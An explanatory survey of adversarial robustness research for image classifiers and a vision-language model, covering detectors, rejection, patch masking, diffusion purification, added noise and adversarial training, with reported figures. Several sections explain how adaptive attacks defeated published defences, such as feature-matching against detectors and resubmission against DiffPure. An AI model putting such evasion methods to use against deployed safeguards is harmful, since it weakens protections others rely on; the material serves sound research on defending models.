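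Recent papers still claim large gains from detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector to a classifier with 55.88% robust accuracy raised the score under an adaptive attack to 83.08%. A much weaker classifier went from 6.84% to 77.44%. These scores count an attacked image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it, so about 71 of the weaker system's 77 points come from images it flagged but did not classify correctly. If the scores held against every possible attack, they would imply, even after subtracting errors on clean images, that a classifier could reach similar accuracy against perturbations half as large. Researchers can't apply this check to results reported only as AUROC, which include most of Krakover and colleagues' results for their CLIP detector.

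### Attacks that the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns every image within ε, including those that no real attacker would find. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that depends on a secret string of bits. Against attackers who knew the design but not the secret, detection stayed between 84% and 90%. But for any given secret, the system is a fixed function, and it may fail on images that those attackers could not find. So the detection result could be correct and useful without implying a robust classifier.

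The theorem also does not apply to stickers and other patches, because researchers usually measure them by the area they cover, a measure that does not obey the triangle inequality. A search that starts from a picture with a small sticker in one corner might reach a picture with a second sticker in the opposite corner. A guarantee against single stickers would not cover that picture, because two small stickers far apart do not count as one larger sticker.

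### When rejection has a cost

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to the definition because it never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the change. Such rejections can do harm, for example when a self-driving car is reading road signs. Their example is CCAT, a defence that rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection against changes of up to 0.4. For 99.3% of the digits, some change of 0.02 or less made CCAT reject the image.

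Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is Tramèr's definition, and with α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy. For problems with two classes, they take any classifier and reject everything within δε of its boundary. They prove that the resulting system's error is at most the classifier's ordinary robust error at distance

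ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

Setting α = 0 and δ = 1/2 gives ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. In general, the best δ is (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. The benefit of rejection disappears as the system has to answer more often. At a budget of 8/255, a system that may reject any altered image needs a classifier robust at 4/255. If it has to answer correctly up to 4/255, it needs one robust at 6/255, and if it may never reject, it needs one robust at 8/255.

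*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) contains a proof that robustness gained through rejection costs clean performance whichever algorithm chooses the inputs to reject.

### Seeing the test images first

A system may do better if it can examine a whole batch of unlabeled test images before it answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learner that can do this and can also abstain will make few errors and reject few ordinary images, even if an attacker with unlimited computing power can choose any test images. The proof applies to classes of functions of limited complexity. Experiments with deep networks have been less encouraging. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, attacked a version of this method and reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.5%.

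Palumbo and colleagues built their method on Tramèr's converse. They adversarially train a classifier on the training images and the unlabelled test batch. The system rejects an image if PGD, a practical approximation to the full search, can change its label with a small further perturbation. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier without rejection had 44.8% robust accuracy. Adding rejection raised this to 63.4%, and also training on the test batch raised it to 73.9%, about five points below the 79% limit implied by the best classifier at 4/255.

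Both of the higher figures count rejections of altered images as successes. The system with rejection alone rejected 38.4% of inputs, and the one that also used the test batch rejected 20.8%. If all the rejected inputs were altered images, the systems classified about 25% and 53% of images correctly. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed, but rejection alone seems to have raised the score while reducing the number of correct answers.

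### Detection and correction with limited computing power

Tramèr's theorem ignores running time, but Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved an equivalence that accounts for it. They compare a defender who only flags a model's mistakes with one who may give a new answer. For classification, anyone who can build one of these defences can build the other with similar computing resources, even if there is no limit on how far the attacker alters the input. A defender who can compute a new label can detect mistakes by flagging the input when the model's label differs. An image has only one correct label, so if the new label is right, the model's must be wrong.

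This equivalence does not provide correct answers for flagged inputs either, because the defender who may give a new answer may also flag the input instead. Gluch and Goldwasser build that defence from a detector by keeping the model's original label and attaching the detector's flag.

The argument does not hold for tasks such as generating text, where two different answers can both be right. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial task on which a defender with a modest amount of fresh data can answer correctly but cannot detect the model's mistakes. Each valid answer is itself a harder question, so an attacker can feed the model its own answers until it fails. Encryption hides how hard the question has become, so the defender cannot tell that it came from an attacker.

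## Finding the alteration and removing it from the image

Flagging an image as attacked does not identify its correct label, but the measurements used to flag it may help recover that label. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used one statistic both to flag attacked images and to work out their original labels. Other defences change the image itself by covering part of it, regenerating it or adding noise to it, and most do so without checking whether it was attacked.

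### A statistic that also points to the true class

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every class and outputs the class with the highest one. Roth and colleagues measured how these scores change when they add random noise to the image. Noise tends to make the classifier slightly less certain about a clean image without favouring any particular alternative, but it tends to move an attacked image's scores back towards the true class. They attribute this to the attack fitting its perturbation so closely to one image that noise partly spoils it. They also mapped the surroundings of attacked images and found the wrong label confined to a narrow cone surrounded by the true class.

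Let y be the label that the classifier gives and z some other class. The log-odds f_{y,z}(x) are the logit of z minus the logit of y, so they are negative as long as the classifier prefers y. The effect of noise η is

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x)

Adding noise to an image changes the model's score for another class z relative to the predicted class y, and this change is larger for some pairs of classes than others. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract the average change for clean training images of class y, divide by the standard deviation, and average the result over many noisy copies of the image. They flag the image if this standardised change exceeds the threshold for any class z. The corrected label is the class that exceeds its threshold by the most.

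Suppose an attacked image of a cat is labelled "dog", with the cat logit 2.0 below the dog logit, and adding noise shrinks the gap to 0.8 on average. If noise shrinks this gap by only 0.1 on average for genuine dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardised change for "cat" is (1.2 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 5.5. The system flags an image if any class's standardised change exceeds a threshold, here 3, and relabels it as the class with the largest change. If "frog" has a change of 3.4 and every other class stays below 3, the corrected label is "cat".

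The average noisy copy in this example still gets the label "dog", because a gap of 0.8 remains. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, moderate noise likewise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other alternative, but usually not enough to make it the highest. Adding noise and using the new label would therefore have failed in most cases.

The method depends on how deep networks behave around attacked images. It would not work on the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the first section because, on average, random noise doesn't change that classifier's score, whether or not the image has been attacked.

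### Reported results, and the attacks that followed

Roth and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the results for their largest network, a Wide-ResNet. The corrected labels come from a refined version of the method, which feeds the standardised changes for all classes together into a small logistic regression trained on attacked images.

| System and attack | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct |
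|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, PGD | – | – | 96.2% | 2.6% |
| With the statistic, PGD | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| With the statistic, attacker aware of it | 4.5% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 56.0% |

Of 1,000 images attacked with ordinary PGD, the classifier alone labeled 26 correctly, and the corrected system labeled 927 correctly. None of the detectors described so far was shown to correct the labels of flagged images on this scale. The method also worked against attacks that were not used to train the logistic regression. On a smaller network, it corrected 92.9% of images from an ℓ2 version of PGD and 77.9% from Carlini and Wagner's attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it detected at least 99.6% of attacks on each of the five networks tested, but Roth and colleagues measured corrected accuracy only on CIFAR-10.

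For the last row of the table, they computed each attack step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation would survive noise. They also tried computing gradients through the statistical test, which worked less well. Because the system still corrected more than half of the images, they concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade the detector.

That conclusion did not last, because this was one of the 13 defences from the first section that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past with tailored attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all of the original papers had already reported tests against attackers who knew about the defence. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) is also about bypassing this detector. Even so, it was one of the two detectors whose figures looked plausible in Tramèr's later audit.

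Tramèr and colleagues list two weaknesses in how the defence was evaluated. The first is a loss function that does not track success, so even maximising it perfectly may not produce a working attack. The averaging attack, for instance, looked for images that stay misclassified under noise rather than images that the test accepts as clean. The second is the choice of target. Against detectors, they often succeeded by taking a genuine image of another class, say a dog, and altering the cat picture until its activations in some inner layer matched the dog's. Noise should then affect the altered cat much as it affects a real dog, leaving little for the statistic to detect. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a comparison of defences, attributes the failure to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

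In *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genomes* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues also try to recover an attacked image's original label from the network's reaction. They argue that most detectors cannot correct the label because the differences they measure carry no information about classes. Their system divides the activations of each layer into a few groups and generates, for each group, a picture that excites it strongly. It stacks the pictures from all layers and passes them to a second network, which predicts both the class and whether the image was attacked. In an attacked image, the stack contains features of both the original class and the wrong one. They report over 90% accuracy at detecting and classifying attacked images in various scenarios. They also suggest that the complicated construction protects the second network from attack,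 but complexity gave little protection to the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, using attacks consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

### A patch confined to one region

A sticker on a road sign is easier to deal with in one respect, because the attacker can change the pixels under it to anything but cannot change the rest of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) relies on this restriction. The defender assumes that the image contains at most one patch of a known maximum size, but does not need to know where it is, what it looks like or whether there is one.

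Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a square patch of 32 by 32, which is about 2% of the area. The patch can sit in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. The defender does not have to try them all, because 36 blank squares of 64 by 64 pixels, arranged in six overlapping rows of six, are enough to guarantee that at least one square hides the patch completely wherever it is. *PatchCleanser* uses these squares as masks in two rounds:

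1. It makes 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask, and classifies them all. If they all get the same label, it outputs that label and stops. Otherwise it notes the majority label and sets aside every copy that disagrees with it.
2. It takes each disagreeing copy and adds a second mask, in each of the 36 positions in turn. If all 36 of these doubly masked pictures keep the label of the disagreeing copy, it outputs that label. If no disagreeing copy passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

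Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a cat "toaster", and only one mask hides the sticker completely. In the first round, 35 copies may be labelled "toaster" and one "cat". In the second round, the sticker is already hidden in the "cat" copy, so further masks only hide a little more of the cat, and all 36 versions are still labelled "cat". The system therefore answers "cat", the minority label from the first round.

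If the sticker is less effective, most copies may be labelled "cat" and a few "toaster". Every "toaster" copy still shows at least part of the sticker. One of the second masks hides the sticker and changes the label to "cat", so the copy fails the test. The system outputs the majority label, again "cat".

Both outcomes are certain if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 such pairs, so the defender can check them all on a labelled test image. If the picture passes, no patch within the assumed size can change the answer, because a mask that hides the patch leaves the same pixels as it would on the clean picture. This is a proof for that picture, and it holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

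On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, *PatchCleanser* labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, and 62.1% met the condition for a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The remaining images have no guarantee, though attacks on them may still fail. The system can also make new mistakes on clean images. If one mask hides a dog's head and the rest of the animal looks like a cat under every second mask, the system will answer "cat" even though the other 35 copies were labelled "dog".

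Here, knowing that any alteration fits inside a small square helps the defender more than knowing that the picture has been altered. The defender can mask each possible location in turn and rely on the 98% of the picture that the attacker did not touch. This takes 36 masks, whereas the search in Tramèr's proof covered about 10^2,931 images. Knowing only that the picture has been altered gives the defender no way to choose between "toaster", "cat" and the other 998 classes.

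The guarantee holds only for the assumed size and number of patches. A larger patch may not fit under any of the masks, and two stickers in opposite corners would require a different set of masks. Masking can't remove an ordinary ℓ∞ perturbation, because it may change all 150,528 colour values in a picture of this size, and a mask that hid them all would hide the whole picture. In a related repair, defenders can find and erase misleading words on an image.

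### Purifying the whole image

For perturbations spread over the whole image, defenders have tried to wash the picture clean before classifying it. The best-known method is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022). It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first mixes the incoming picture x with random noise η:

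x̃ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

It then runs the diffusion model from this point until the noise is gone and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to overwhelm the perturbation while leaving the main shapes visible, and the diffusion model fills in fine detail like that in natural images.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original image is kept. If α is close to 1, much of the perturbation remains. If it is too small, too little of the image is left to guide the diffusion model, which may produce a realistic picture of something else. The diffusion model also replaces real detail, so some loss of accuracy on clean images is hard to avoid.

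With a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 89.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.6% on images attacked at 8/255. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on images attacked at 4/255 was 40.9%. Neither classifier had adversarial training, so without purification a strong attack would have reduced the accuracy of both to near zero.

DiffPure's robust accuracy was hard to verify because an attack that accounts for the defence needs the gradient through the entire chain of denoising steps. Computing this gradient takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes it on every run. If an attack approximates the gradient poorly, it will fail and make the defence look stronger than it is. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran PGD with better gradients, averaged over many random runs, and reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10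 from 70.6% to about 47%. In the same year, *DiffAttack*, by Kang, Song and Li, lowered the robust accuracy of purification defences by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet compared with earlier attacks.

In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu object to how the tests count success. Most tests purify each attacked image once, but an attacker whose image fails can often resubmit it and have it purified with different random noise. If purification worked 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, the attacker would have an 83% chance of causing at least one wrong answer in five attempts. Kassis and colleagues found that the defence collapsed once they corrected the gradients and allowed for resubmission. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some of the robustness, but they then designed a perturbation that defeated the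 vote too.

DiffPure therefore still gives some protection against attackers who do not compute gradients through it or who have only one attempt, but its original figures do not show how well it withstands a determined attacker with full access. The figure for *PatchCleanser* has not declined in the same way, because it counts images for which a proof of robustness exists, while DiffPure's counts images on which the attacks tried so far have failed.

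### Random noise in front of a vision-language model

A repair that takes much less compute is to add the noise and leave out the diffusion model. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, this was generally not enough to restore a classifier's label. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that it works surprisingly well on a vision-language model.

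The experiments used LLaVA, an open model that joins CLIP's vision encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters. LLaVA wrote captions and answered questions about 500 images from each of six datasets. Captions were scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, and answers were scored by accuracy. The attack was an ensemble version of PGD at 8/255, computed with the model's own gradients. It changed the output completely. In one example, the attacked model described a baseball player waiting to hit the ball as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage.

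The table gives average scores for the undefended model and for two versions with adversarially trained vision encoders, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L, as a basis for judging the effect of noise.

| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

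When Malik and colleagues added uniform or Gaussian noise to each image before the undefended model processed it, the model's scores on attacked images rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, and its scores on clean images hardly fell. Adding noise takes almost no computation, unlike retraining a vision encoder, which takes a lot. But robust models still perform well below normal under attack. Even the version with AdvXLCLIP-L gets less than half its clean caption score when attacked.

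Comparing the vectors that the vision encoder produces for a clean image and its attacked version helps explain why noise works. For ordinary CLIP, their similarity was 0.53, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding noise to the attacked image raised it to 0.71. Noise also moved the vectors of attacked images much further than those of clean images. This is close to what Roth and colleagues saw in classifiers in 2019, where the wrong answer occupied a small, unstable region and noise pushed the image out of it toward the correct answer. With an adversarially trained encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could raise it only a little.

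The repair happens before the language model receives anything. LLaVA gets vectors that describe the picture more accurately, but no information that an attack occurred. Malik and colleagues also tried mentioning the attack in the prompt, which helped the undefended model only slightly.

Adding noise can also make a model's captions worse. In a separate test without any attack, raising Gaussian noise from the mildest to the harshest of five levels lowered the undefended model's caption score on COCO, a standard set of photographs, by about 34%. A defender therefore has to choose a noise level that disturbs the perturbation more than the picture.

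Malik and colleagues recommend the method only where the attacker does not know that the user transforms the image before giving it to the model. They call this a black-box setting, although the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and gradients. They also tested an attacker who expects noise and averages the loss over many noisy copies. The method still substantially improved the undefended model, but they state that this improvement does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. The history of *The Odds are Odd* supports this caution, since that defence also survived an averaging attack before others broke it with a better objective.

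### Which of these methods need a detector

*PatchCleanser*, DiffPure and the noise that Malik and colleagues add need no detector. They treat every image the same way, attacked or not, which is possible because the treatment does limited harm to clean images. Roth and colleagues do compute a flag, but their simplest correction rule does not depend on it. The rule compares all the classes at once, including the current label, and the image counts as attacked if the rule picks a different class. The system built by Chen, Li and colleagues also predicts a class for every image, and its flag shows whether that class is a correction.

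A detector can still reduce computation. *PatchCleanser* runs the classifier at least 36 times on every picture, and DiffPure runs a large denoising network many times. If attacks are rare, an operator might purify only the images that a detector flags, which would also keep most clean images from losing detail.

Purifying only the images that a detector flags saves computation but gives less protection than purifying every image. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and purification restores the right label on 70% of attacked images, whether or not the detector catches them. Purifying everything corrects 700 of 1,000 successful attacks. Purifying only the flagged images corrects 630, because the 100 that the detector misses go straight to the classifier. An attacker who knows about this setup can also target the detector alone, since images that get past it are never purified.

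## Training a model on adversarial examples

Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, which changes its weights. Defenses that use masks, noise or diffusion models change only the input image.

### Minimising the loss at the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst altered version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

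min_θ E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the maximum runs over every perturbation δ within the budget, and E averages over images x with their labels y. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. If the loss at the true maximum is small for some image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so PGD stands in for it, and what would have been a guarantee becomes an estimate.

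With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8/255 of the original, then run seven steps of PGD against the current weights, with a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the labels of the clean ones.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

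After step 4 the attacked images are out of date, because they were computed for the old weights, so the same cat image gets a new perturbation the next time it is used. Each of the seven attack steps needs its own pass through the network, so the method takes a lot of computation. Step 4 also simplifies the calculation by treating the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a deep network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

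Standard adversarial training does not mark which images have been attacked. The model receives each image as a grid of colour values, paired with its correct label. An attacked picture of a cat is still labelled "cat", even if the current weights classify it as "dog". The developer's knowledge of the attack enters the model only through this pairing. After training, the network applies the same weights to clean and attacked images, though a few designs send attacked images through a separate path.

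The cat-and-dog classifier from the first section shows what happens to the weights. Suppose that 200 of its 3,072 colour values, the ones around the ears, contribute 0.001 each to the cat picture's score, and the other 2,872 contribute about 0.0001 each. The total is 0.2 + 0.3 = +0.5. An attack of 8/255 lowers every contribution by about 0.0003. The ear values still contribute roughly two thirds as much as before, but the other contributions turn negative, and the total falls to 0.14 − 0.60 = −0.46.

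On attacked pictures, the faint values only add to the loss, so adversarial training pushes their weights towards zero. With those weights at zero, the clean picture scores +0.2 and the attacked one +0.14, and the classifier labels both "cat". But it no longer uses the faint values, which supplied more than half of the clean picture's original score. In a clean picture of a cat with its ears out of view, they might have been the only evidence of a cat.

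### Why an unchanged network keeps making the error

The faint values are a toy version of what Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call non-robust features. In their framework a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

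E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker has done their worst:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

where the minimum again runs over the perturbations within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Training for accuracy alone rewards both kinds equally, since a faint texture that predicts "cat" lowers the loss just as well as a pair of ears does.

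Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier output that class, and labeled the altered image with it. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled "ship". They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

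"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) reports the accuracy of networks trained on images that had been slightly altered to make an earlier network see a chosen wrong class, then labelled as that class. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. When a fixed rule gave every image of a class the same wrong label, as if every cat were labelled "dog", the network got 43.7%. This result is more striking because the visible content of the training images was consistently misleading. A network that had learned from that content would have repeated the wrong labels on the test photographs and scored close to zero. On Restricted ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for random labels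 and 64.4% for the fixed rule, against 96.6% for ordinary training.

Only the perturbations connected these pictures to their labels. If a network can learn to recognise real dogs from perturbations towards "dog", those perturbations must contain patterns that also appear in real dog photographs. On this reading, the classifier that labels the attacked cat a dog is adding up evidence as it was trained to, and the picture does contain some evidence for "dog" that people can't see.

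Detecting an adversarial example does not change the weights through which its patterns raise the network's score for "dog". Those weights also help the network recognise ordinary dogs, so an engineer cannot delete them without losing some accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training reduces the patterns' influence by making them unreliable evidence for the label during training. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because the perturbation budget is based on which pictures people consider the same, and training for accuracy alone does not include that judgement.

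Two further experiments support the account. In one, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained model uses. For each image, they altered an unrelated picture until its final activations in that model matched those of the original. Training on the rebuilt images without any attacks produced a network with considerable robust accuracy. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary model instead, the resulting network had almost none.

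In the other experiment, on transfer attacks, the researchers trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network. Different networks seem to learn the same faint patterns, so the same perturbation works on them.

They also worked out a small case exactly. Two classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which measures the spread in each direction. The best classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget keeps the mean and replaces Σ with

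Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget, roughly speaking. Take one direction with mean 1 and variance 1, and a narrow one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.001. The narrow direction separates the classes better and gets a weight of 100, against 1 for the wide one. But an attacker needs to move an image by only 0.2 to carry it from one class's mean to the other's. With 1/λ = 0.01, the narrow direction's weight drops from 100 to about 7, while the wide one's barely moves, from 1 to 0.98.

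### Objections to the feature account

In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that fool a network but contain no useful features, since another network trained on them learns nothing. They also don't transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept the result and say they never ruled out other causes of adversarial examples. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, and that as long as they do, a network trained only for accuracy will be vulnerable to attack. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how many of the errors a real attacker causes come from perturbations like Nakkiran's.

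Gabriel Goh pointed out that in the relabelling experiment, a perturbation towards "dog" might also add a trace of visible dog, so the new network could be learning from ordinary features. He found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy in the random-target set. It seems unlikely to explain the 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule, because there the visible content points strongly to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the definition of a non-robust feature includes odd cases, such as a robust feature mixed with useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but reply that networks relying on such mixtures would not have done well in their experiments.

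Other critics question whether these patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares robust and non-robust features across training paradigms. The original experiment used supervised classifiers both to make the perturbations and to learn from them, so it cannot show that the patterns would be useful to a network that learned about images in some other way. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether the patterns are real aspects of the world that people miss or artifacts, like regularities left by a camera or a file format. It also cites experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for some kinds of adversarial image well above chance, so human vision may be at least partly sensitive to the patterns.

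### Progress since 2017

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same design got 95.2% on clean images. Network size mattered a great deal. A robust classifier needs a more intricate decision boundary than an ordinary one because it has to keep a whole box of altered versions of each training image on the right side, not just the image itself. When very small networks were trained against PGD, they output the same class for every image.

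Attackers without access to the model did much worse. Under a shorter, seven-step PGD attack, the model correctly labelled 50.0% of images when the attacker computed the attack on the model itself, 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when the attacker used a network with ordinary training.

By late 2020 the leading entry on RobustBench had reached 65.87%. Much of the later progress came from more training data, the bottleneck that Tramèr pointed to. Researchers began using diffusion models to generate millions of artificial training images.

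Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far this can go. They trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, and fitted the loss L to a formula of the kind used for language models:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. B and E depend on how closely the artificial pictures resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E.

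According to the fit, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had been trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total compute, beat the record-holder, which had 267 million weights, by about a percentage point. With a bigger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, against a previous best of 71.07%, and 93.68% on clean images. Training this classifier, which sorts tiny images into ten categories, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that this is at least a fortieth of what it took to train Llama 7B, a general-purpose language model.

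Adversarial training on ImageNet needed a different way to limit computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network called AdvXL with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Most of the training used shrunken pictures and weak attacks, and only a short final stage used full-size pictures and stronger attacks. In a trial on a smaller network, halving the pictures' width and height cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. AdvXL reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which was 11.4 points above the previous record. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, from 2025, reports 71.54% using artificial images, an improvement of about half a point.

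| Model | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD) | seven-step PGD on the standard training set |
| RobustBench leader, late 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 267 million weights |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 500 million images, over 10²¹ operations |
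| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 1 billion weights, about 5 billion small images, then 45 million larger ones |

The image counts include repeats. The 2017 figure would probably be somewhat lower under AutoAttack. The ImageNet row is not comparable with the others because it has a hundred times as many classes and half the perturbation budget.

### The errors that remain inside the budget

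Even the 2024 CIFAR-10 model gets more than a quarter of attacked images wrong, using perturbations of exactly the size and type it trained on. More scale would help only slowly. The fitted formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest run, so the exact figure means little, but it is much safer to believe that scale alone won't reach 90%.

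The formula's plateau at about 90% is explained by estimated human accuracy on the attacked images, which is close to that level. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best model, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

Many of the images were no longer adversarial examples, because a person would not give them the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of them as invalid, based on answers from the three people and GPT-4. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the model's prediction. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it still misclassifies 1,902 images that count as recognisable.

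This fits the feature account rather well. An attack on an ordinary network can use faint patterns that people don't notice. If adversarial training has made the network rely less on those patterns, the attacker also has to change the features people look at, and at 32 by 32 pixels a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make a blurry horse look like something else. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues also found that images made to attack robust networks fool people more easily. However, the 90% figure comes from a panel of only three colleagues, and the attacks targeted the network, so it doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed to fool them.

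### Larger budgets and other kinds of change

Adversarial training covers a chosen set of perturbations, but an attacker can use others. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network kept at least 89.3% accuracy against every attack they tried within that budget, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it. The decline can also be gradual. FARE, the adversarially trained vision encoder from the previous section, was trained with a budget of 4/255. In Malik and colleagues' tests with a single PGD-type attack, a vision-language model using FARE scored 87.6 for captions on clean images, 55.0 at 4/255 and 39.0 at 8/255.

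Training on one type of perturbation gives some protection against others, but the amount varies. AdvXL, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, labelled 70.4% of images correctly under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, but only 46.7% under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 75. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so this attacker could move 75 colour values from one end of the scale to the other and leave the remaining 150,000 unchanged. The ℓ2 attacker could do that to only four. Such concentrated changes go far beyond 4/255 at the points they touch, and nothing in the training resembled them. Both accuracy figures were still more than ten points higher than those of earlier ℓ∞-trained models.

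### Learning to recognise one attack

Adversarial training can teach a model to detect a perturbation and exploit it. This can happen when a developer saves computation by replacing PGD with the one-step fast gradient sign method. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that some ImageNet models trained on adversarial examples were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and attributes this to label leaking. The attack uses the true label to decide which way to push each pixel value, so the perturbation reveals the label, and the model can learn to decode it.

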